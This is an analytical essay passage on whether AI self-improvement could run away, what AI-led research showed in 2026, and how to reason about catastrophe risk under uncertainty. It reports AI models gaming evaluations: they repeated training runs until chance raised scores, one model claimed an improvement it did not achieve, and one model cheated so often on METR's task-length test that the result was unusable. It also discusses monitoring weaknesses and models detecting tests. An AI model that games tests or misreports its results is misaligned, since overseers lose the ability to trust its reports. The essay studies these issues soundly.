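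Thorstad argues that ideas become harder to find, just as someone fishing in a pond catches the easiest fish first and takes longer over each later catch. In the United States, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. He also cites the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research since the 1970s. He argues that replacing the researchers with AI would not solve this, because the difficulty lies in the problem rather than in who works on it. Naam's arithmetic about designing minds relied on a similar assumption.

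Thorstad adds that a single bottleneck, such as the time needed to build a factory or mine materials for chips, can hold up the whole process, much as waiting for experiments does.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was Turing, who seemed only somewhat more able than an average person but helped create the computer. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the relationship would last through many rounds of improvement.

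Bostrom calculates an AI's rate of improvement by dividing the effort that goes into improving it by "recalcitrance", the effort each unit of improvement takes. In one of his models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. To get this result, he assumes that improvement becomes easier as the AI becomes more intelligent, because computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months while the effort needed to double it stayed roughly constant. But that effort rose, as the eighteenfold fall in research productivity shows.

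Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings and in weather forecasting. The evidence from games is weak, because a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Weather forecasting is a better example. If errors grow exponentially, each extra day of useful forecast requires several times the precision of the last, so we should expect roughly linear progress.

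His argument is strong against the claim that self-improvement would quickly produce almost unlimited intelligence. It is less reassuring about catastrophe, which might not require an AI a thousand times as intelligent as people by any measure. An AI that improved a great deal and then stopped could still be dangerous.

### When growth runs away and when it levels off

Ideas can get harder to find without stopping an explosion, if the supply of researchers grows fast enough. Ord explains this with an equation that economists use. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling *A* lets the same chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers. With a fixed number of chips, the speed at which *A* grows is

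speed = constant × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

Here λ describes how much extra researchers help. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and lower if they get in one another's way. β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2. Each doubling of *A* then takes about 13% less time than the one before, so *A* approaches infinity by a definite date. If β is 0.8 instead, the exponent is 0.8. Each doubling then takes about 15% longer than the one before, so *A* keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls.

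Small differences in λ and β therefore have enormous consequences, and nobody can measure either precisely. Ord also thinks the equation makes an explosion look too easy. It treats improvement as continuous, but each new AI takes time to design, train and deploy before it can help build the next one. He calls this the generation time and proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if infinitely many generations fit into that time and their gains add up without limit. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, growth stays finite at every date, however large the gain in each generation.

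The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case of runaway growth in 1985. Suppose that AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

computers would become infinitely fast after four years. But the tenth doubling would have to take about a day and a half, and the twentieth two minutes, which is not long enough to manufacture and install a chip.

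Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than three months. This limit makes no difference for the first 3.75 years, during which computers become 16 times as fast. After that, their speed doubles every three months. They are 512 times as fast after five years, and more than 500 million times as fast after ten. Their speed never becomes infinite, but it doesn't level off either.

For growth to level off, there has to be a ceiling. In logistic growth, the growth rate falls in proportion to the room that is left:

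growth rate = *k* × (1 − *A* / *K*)

where *k* is the initial growth rate and *K* is the ceiling. The table compares growth that doubles every year forever with logistic growth that starts at nearly the same rate but has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 |

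After five years the two differ by only 3%, which is too little for any existing measure of AI to detect. Rapid progress so far is therefore poor evidence about where progress will end. This weakens both forecasts that extrapolate the present trend and claims that a ceiling must be near.

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling.

| Ceiling | Why growth might stop there |
| --- | --- |
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and cannot foresee chaotic events |
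| Resources | The solar system has only one star, and expanding beyond it is slow |
| The type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows |
| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may not be the best use of the same computing power |
| Training data | The data may lack what an AI needs for some skills, such as knowledge that people never put into words |
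| The starting system | The first self-improving AI may have weaknesses that halt it before it meets any of the other limits |

Self-improvement could therefore stop far below the highest possible intelligence. The stopping point might still be far above human intelligence or only slightly above it, and the equations don't determine which. Ord considers it plausible that growth will speed up as AI takes over the research, settle into a much faster exponential and finally flatten out. He does not find this reassuring. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would happen each year, and governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond.

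### AI research by AI in 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works entirely alone, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Claude had not reached level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

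The estimate depends on AI's judgment of its own work. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, an agent based on Claude classified 15,000 tasks. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI judge its own work and the lack of standard methods. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the figure, as long as the grading did not become more generous.

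If the 26% of the work that AI leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be higher, because AI also helps with most of the rest, or lower, because people still have to check what it does. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast.

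METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October as a year before, but the estimate had a wide range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cautions that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

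*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI can make a discovery from beginning to end. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. For comparison, it used a method that people had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

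On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure falls to 15% after an adjustment for time, and the model seems to have achieved this gain by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement, though the model reported one. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both acknowledged in their records that this would inflate their results. GPT-5.6 Sol's report did not mention the repeats.

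Newer models that had probably read the paper did better but still failed to match its results, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they say recent models score far better than models of a year earlier would have.

This is good evidence that the two models could not reliably do the whole job. It is weaker evidence that they were worse than human researchers, because Epoch AI chose a human method that had already succeeded. Many people try to invent training methods, and most of their attempts never become papers, so most human researchers might also have failed with the same 3,000 hours.

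AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a different test with a similar result. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the main questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried those two models and four others on its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

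AI does better when a task has a clear score. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that improved a piece of code used in AlphaFold by more than 15% over the best human version. Experts said its strategy was like that of the best people, but better executed. The article contrasts such results with Muon, a training method that people invented in 2024. In a contest to train a small language model quickly, Muon cut the time by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. The AI agents that joined the contest late added far less, though by then people had made the easier improvements.

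AI has also improved at choosing what to try next, though this is harder to score. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

AI has also improved beyond what some tests can reliably measure. METR measures the length of task an AI can complete half the time, based on how many hours the task would take a skilled human. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated so often that the result depended on how the cheating was counted. The result was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours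 if it counted as success (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). METR considered neither figure reliable. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Even a perfect result on this measure would not imply unlimited intelligence. Ord observes that the figure could rise to infinity if an AI became completely reliable at the kinds of task in the test. Such an AI might still be unable to learn from experience or have an original idea.

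### Testing prediction and self-improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about forecasting is the easiest to test. Researchers could give each new AI model and a team of superforecasters the same questions about the coming months and the same access to the news. If the models' scores became much better than the team's, people were not near the limit of what can be predicted. If the scores stopped improving at about the team's level while the same models kept getting better at mathematics, most of the remaining error would probably be chance.

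To learn whether self-improvement is speeding up, forecasters need to know how long each generation of AI takes to produce the next. Ord suggests that governments require companies to report this. The figure would be most useful with the amount of computing each generation used, because a company can also progress faster by buying more chips. If generations kept getting shorter and the gains from a fixed amount of computing did not shrink, AI would be overcoming the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If each gain took longer than the last despite far more AI labor, Thorstad would be right. Forecasters still could not detect a distant ceiling from several years of such figures, but they could see how fast AI was approaching the abilities that worry them.

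Epoch AI could repeat its test with every new model, using human methods too recent for the model to have read about. It would also need to give human researchers the same starting point and the same 3,000 hours, so that it didn't compare models only with people who had succeeded. OpenRSI, an early-stage project, plans larger tests in which agents try to improve on real human recipes for training models. Some of its sample tasks use around 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips per run.

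An average can hide bottlenecks, so finding them requires data on individual tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI has automated each. If companies also published how long each task took, we could find the bottleneck by looking for a task that stayed slow while the others sped up. AI might get past the bottleneck within months, or it might take years if the bottleneck is something like building a chip factory.

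## What follows for risk forecasts from not understanding intelligence

Even complete records of AI research would not show forecasters where a distant ceiling lies. Skeptics add that nobody has defined intelligence or knows how it works. Someone who accepts all this could still conclude that the risk of AI catastrophe is low, that nobody can put a probability on it, or that people should give a probability but expect to revise it heavily as they learn more. A government that thinks the risk is low can ignore it, while one that expects to revise its estimate heavily has good reason to pay for research that would improve the estimate.

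### Whether ignorance makes the risk low

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen, of the blog Marginal Revolution, argued that people should not worry much about extinction from AI. Nobody foresaw the effects of printing or fossil fuels at the start, and Cowen thinks nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. He called extinction a "distant possibility", but said the same of every other particular future, and concluded that people should go ahead with AI. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth, Alexander argues, people would not be reassured by having no idea what the aliens wanted.

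A defender of Cowen could say that hardly anything kills off humanity, so the estimate should stay very low until someone gives a strong reason to raise it. But the estimate depends on which past cases are counted as similar. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has wiped people out, which suggests a risk near 0%. Alexander counters that a more intelligent human species has replaced a less intelligent one about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%.

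His list of species is shaky, because anthropologists often don't know why the earlier ones disappeared. But the list of inventions is too short to be very comforting. Laplace's rule of succession, applied to a hundred inventions and no extinctions, puts the chance that the next invention kills everyone at 1/102, or about 1%. This estimate is crude, but the record alone can't justify a much lower one. The record also can't include an invention that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to count it.

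Another defense, counting possibilities, fails because the result depends on how many outcomes someone lists. If the starship's arrival could end in a hundred ways and everyone dies in only one of them, this method puts the risk at 1%, but anyone could lower that figure by adding harmless endings, such as aliens who come to give gifts. Alexander's own rule, that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%, has a similar defect. A person who knows nothing about a neighbor's car would have to give 50% each to its being red, blue and white, which adds up to 150%. Ignorance alone therefore justifies neither 1% nor 50%. Alexander does not rely on this rule for AI, where he puts the chance of human extinction at 33% after thinking about the question at length.

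A lack of proof does not make a probability zero. Astral Codex Ten recalls that early in the coronavirus outbreak, doctors assured people there was no evidence that the virus spread from person to person, before anyone had studied whether it did.

Cowen's better argument is that destruction is easier to describe than the many adjustments that let a society survive a new technology, so people who argue about the future for long enough tend to talk themselves into pessimism. This is a good reason to distrust an estimate that someone reached by imagining disasters. But the argument relies on a claim about how people reason, not on ignorance about intelligence. People can also underestimate a danger because they can't imagine how it would happen, just as a weak chess player often can't see how a grandmaster could win from the position on the board.

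A reader's comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* observes that radical uncertainty would make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. Ignorance about intelligence therefore counts against MIRI's estimate of more than 90% as well as against estimates close to zero.

### A calculation with invented numbers

A forecaster can be ignorant of the ceiling and still have an estimate. All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that AI may level off slightly above the human level, well above it, or far above it. The forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 0% if the ceiling is low, 2% if it is in the middle and 10% if it is high. With no idea where the ceiling is, the forecaster gives each possibility a chance of one in three. The overall risk is then

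(⅓ × 0%) + (⅓ × 2%) + (⅓ × 10%) = 4%

Other weights give very different results.

| Chance of a low ceiling (risk 0%) | Chance of a middle ceiling (risk 2%) | Chance of a high ceiling (risk 10%) | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in three | One in three | One in three | 4% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 8.2% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.12% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

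The largest figure in the table is almost seventy times the smallest nonzero figure, and changing the other assumptions matters just as much. If a high ceiling meant a 90% risk, equal weights would give about 31%. If the forecaster instead split the low ceiling into "exactly human" and "slightly above human" and weighted all four possibilities equally, the result would be 3%. Anyone who reports 4% as a measurement is mistaken, because the figure depends on these assumptions.

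Yet the overall risk is zero only in the last row, where the forecaster is certain that the ceiling is low. Skeptics who say that nobody knows where the ceiling is cannot also be certain that it is low. To get close to zero, they need a reason to think that the ceiling is low or that people could control even a very capable AI. Kelly offers a reason of the first kind, and Narayanan and Kapoor offer both kinds, but these are claims to know something about intelligence or control.

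The same example shows what it means to hold an estimate loosely. Suppose researchers are about to learn whether AI can become far better than superforecasters at predicting world events. The forecaster thinks the chance that it can is 10% if the ceiling is low, 50% if it is in the middle and 90% if it is high. If AI succeeds, Bayes' rule raises the chance of a high ceiling from 33% to 60%, and the estimated risk rises from 4% to 6.7%. If AI fails, the estimated risk drops to 1.3%, about a fifth of what it would be after a success. By contrast, a gambler who knows that a European roulette wheel is fair puts the chance of any given number at 1 in 37, and watching a thousand spins would not change that estimate.

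### Whether anyone can give a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor object that a figure like 4% has no basis, because forecasters have no record of similar catastrophes and no precise model of how one would happen. Whether this means nobody can give a probability depends on what a probability is.

On one view, a probability is how often something happens across many similar cases. AI can kill everyone at most once, and no similar cases exist, so on this view the probability of that happening is undefined. In 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey instead treated a probability as the strength of a person's belief, which shows in the bets that person would accept. Someone who would spend up to $4 on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow gives rain a probability of 4%. A bet on extinction would have to work differently, since the winner could not collect. On Ramsey's view, people can assign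 a probability to something they know little about, though their ignorance can make that probability a poor guide.

The economist John Maynard Keynes thought that the probability of some outcomes cannot be calculated. In 1937 he gave the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years later as examples, and wrote, "We simply do not know." War came two years later. A government that agreed with him in 1937 would still have been foolish to conclude that it need not prepare for war.

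Some people who reject single figures give ranges instead. In the invented example, a forecaster who refused to weight the three ceilings could still report a risk between 0% and 10%. This may be more honest than 4%, but it doesn't justify calling the risk low. Skeptics who deny that anyone can give a probability can consistently object to MIRI's figure, but they then need a separate argument to call a takeover "highly unlikely", as Kelly does.

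### Popper and Deutsch on the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper had a deeper reason for doubting long-range forecasts. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the course of history depends heavily on what people discover, and that nobody can predict future discoveries by rational or scientific methods. Someone who could write out next year's proof today would already have found it. Popper concluded that nobody can predict the course of history.

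The physicist David Deutsch applied this argument to the survival of civilization in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He contrasted civilization's future with Russian roulette, in which the player knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The future of civilization depends on knowledge that nobody has created yet, so nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities. Deutsch calls attempts to do so prophecy, and thinks they lean toward pessimism because people can see problems coming but not the solutions they will find. For example, Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would always press against the food supply, but he could not have known about synthetic fertilizer, which chemists developed more than a century later.

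Whether AI causes a catastrophe will depend on how people learn to build and control it, and much of that knowledge does not exist. This is the skeptics' best argument against precise risk figures.

But Popper denied only that people could predict developments that depend on new knowledge. He accepted forecasts of what would happen under stated conditions. And people can sometimes predict that a problem will be solved without knowing what the solution will be. For decades, chipmakers correctly assumed in their planning that engineers would keep finding ways to shrink transistors.

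Unforeseen discoveries can also be harmful. Malthus did not foresee fertilizer, but he didn't foresee nerve gas or hydrogen bombs either. Deutsch's separate reason for optimism, quoted in *Wizards and prophets of AI*, is that whatever the laws of nature allow is achievable "given the right knowledge". The essay argues that this should worry people, because an AI that could create knowledge could also overcome obstacles, including those people put in its way. Deutsch regards a machine that could create new explanations as a person, with basically the same kind of mind as ours. That view might make such a machine less frightening, but it is a substantive theory about minds that doesn't follow from discoveries being unpredictable.

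### Rutherford, Simon and a hydrogen bomb

Missing knowledge has misled experts in both directions. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who looked to atoms as a source of power was "talking moonshine". Rutherford knew that breaking up a nucleus could release energy, but physicists had to fire a huge number of particles to hit one nucleus, which used far more energy than it released. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon afterward thought of a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that breaks up releases neutrons that break up others. The first nuclear reactor ran in December 1942. Rutherford was right about the processes he knew of, and skeptics who say that no known method leads to superintelligence could likewise be right about today's methods but fail to foresee one discovered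 in the next ten years.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made the opposite mistake in 1965, when he wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. He had reasons for optimism, since he had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, and another researcher's program played good checkers. But he did not know how much harder it would be to make a machine that could see, move around or hold a conversation, and in 1985 computers still couldn't reliably follow ordinary speech.

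These examples show that expertise does little to prevent mistakes when an important fact is missing, and that someone who doesn't know what is missing can't tell whether it would make the technology easier or harder to build. They don't show which mistake is more common, because people remember the striking cases.

Scientists make errors even in subjects they understand well. Cegłowski trusted the Los Alamos calculation about whether a nuclear bomb could set the atmosphere on fire because physicists understood nuclear reactions. But in the 1954 Castle Bravo test, physicists from the same laboratory expected a hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. The actual force was 15 million tons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in its fuel would hardly react.

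The chance that an argument is wrong limits how extreme an estimate based on it can be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a skeptic has an argument that the risk from AI is one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and the risk in that case is 5%, the overall risk is at least

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

or one in 2,000, which is five hundred times as high as the argument implies. The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. If someone has an argument for a 99% chance of catastrophe, but there is a 30% chance that it is mistaken and the risk would then be 5%, the overall risk is about 71%. Someone who wants to defend a figure close to 0% or 100% has to be extremely sure of the argument behind it, which is difficult for anyone who admits that people don't understand intelligence.

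### Precaution and imaginary dangers

Skeptics worry that this way of arguing could justify taking any imagined danger seriously, since nobody can prove, for example, that a radio telescope won't wake a hostile god. In 2007 Yudkowsky described an extreme version of the problem, which he called "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic to kill an unimaginable number of people. If the victim multiplies any fixed, nonzero probability by the number of deaths, a large enough threat will always justify paying.

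The answer is that people need some evidence for a danger before they give it a probability worth acting on. No evidence suggests that using the telescope is more likely to wake the god than switching it off. AI is different because companies are spending enormous sums to build systems that outperform people at most work. Some of these systems already outperform people in particular fields, and researchers have described how developers might lose control of them. But this answer concedes that ignorance is not itself a reason for alarm. The reason has to come from evidence about AI, and ignorance only makes the danger harder to dismiss. Alexander's astronomers have already seen the starship, but nobody has yet seen a superintelligence, so his comparison is too favorable to his own side.

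A danger that probably won't happen can still deserve attention if there is some evidence for it. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* quotes a passage about people who said the coronavirus probably wouldn't become a disaster. With Wuhan already under lockdown, they could hardly have put the chance below 10%, and a 10% chance of a pandemic that kills hundreds of thousands of people should have been the headline.

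The precautions that an uncertain estimate justifies depend on how much people would have to spend or give up. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of catastrophe by a quarter. It would lower the risk by one percentage point in the first row of the table, and by 0.03 points, or about one chance in 3,300, in the row with a 0.12% risk. Independent testing of new models would be worth the money in either case. A decades-long ban on a whole branch of research might be justified only at the higher risk. A fragile estimate is therefore a much better argument for cheap, reversible measures than for drastic ones.

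Deutsch objects to "blind pessimism", his term for avoiding everything not known to be safe. A society that followed this rule would avoid discoveries it needed to survive other dangers. This is a serious objection to halting AI indefinitely, but not to studying how to control it, which would create the sort of knowledge Deutsch wants.

### The record of recent forecasts

Since March 2025, forecasts about AI have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions by several groups, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

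| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026 (Todd, who expected more than most) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
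| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Year when AI solves an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | 2026 |

Earlier forecasts by experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, according to a 2025 paper mentioned in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

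However, the errors in the table are not independent. AI progress sped up after 2024, and Todd explains that many of his forecasts were too low because he wasn't sure the faster trend would last. A single change in the trend could therefore make nearly all forecasters wrong on nearly every question. If progress slowed just as unexpectedly, the same people's forecasts could all be too high.

Forecasters still expect broader abilities to take longer to arrive. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times what people cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100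 that such AI existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

Experts gave a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by 2050 on the condition that people reach it this century, so their overall chance of reaching it by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The panel also answered months before September 2026, when, as Todd recounts, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. Its forecasts for the length of software tasks AI could complete by the end of 2026 were between three and four hours, and a new model passed three hours before the survey closed. This makes 2050 look late, but nobody has a reliable way to convert an error about software tasks into a number of years. Someone could greatly underestimate how fast AI will improve at programming and still be right that it will take decades to master every office job at a reasonable price.

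### Why the record does not confirm forecasts of catastrophe

Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people who fear AI correctly predicted its very fast improvement, which some of them treat as proof that they were right all along. But such people often also predicted economic growth, job losses and radical changes to daily life, and he asks where those are. Todd likewise found that most forecasters had correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

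The same distinction explains how critics can read the record in the opposite way. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock's claim that almost all of the doomers' predictions have been wrong. Mock is thinking mostly of politics, and complains that the doomers never considered what officials would do with a technology they had heard was pivotal in history. Neither Mock nor Todd has assessed the forecast of catastrophe, because its deadline has not passed.

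An observation supports one theory over another only if it was more likely under that theory. MIRI expected AI to become far more capable, but so did Narayanan and Kapoor, who think people can keep capable systems under control. Rapid progress therefore does little to decide between them. It counts against skeptics such as Dettmers who expected progress to stall, and it removes one reason for thinking that catastrophe is unlikely. But the case for catastrophe also depends on AI systems acquiring bad goals and defeating people's attempts to stop them, and even a perfect forecast of test scores would not show whether they will do either.

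Skill at ordinary forecasts may not carry over to conditional questions, which ask what would follow if something else happened. Whether a superhuman AI would take control is one such question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, even AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions.

Humanity's survival so far is equally weak evidence on the other side. A comment on Astral Codex Ten describes a common argument that people feared models trained with a certain amount of computation, then models trained with ten times as much, and that each turned out to be safe. A skater who heads out across a frozen lake despite repeated warnings learns that the people on the shore are nervous and that the ice behind is thick. The skater has some reason to take the next warning less seriously, but still knows little about the ice in the middle.

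### METR's review of Anthropic's models

Forecasters can learn more by examining particular AI systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addressed the danger that the company's models were misaligned, meaning that they had aims their developers did not intend. It based its case on eight main claims, including that the models were unlikely to be concealing strong abilities and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affected everything they did.

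METR reviewed that part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

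This is a far better basis for calling a risk low than ignorance about intelligence, because it depends on what particular models could and could not do. But it goes out of date as models improve, and METR later estimated that Anthropic's were improving about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic warned that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might detect tests more often than it believes. Once a model can do catastrophic harm, a low risk estimate will have to rest on evidence about its aims and about people's ability to stop it, and METR found Anthropic's evidence weakest in these areas.
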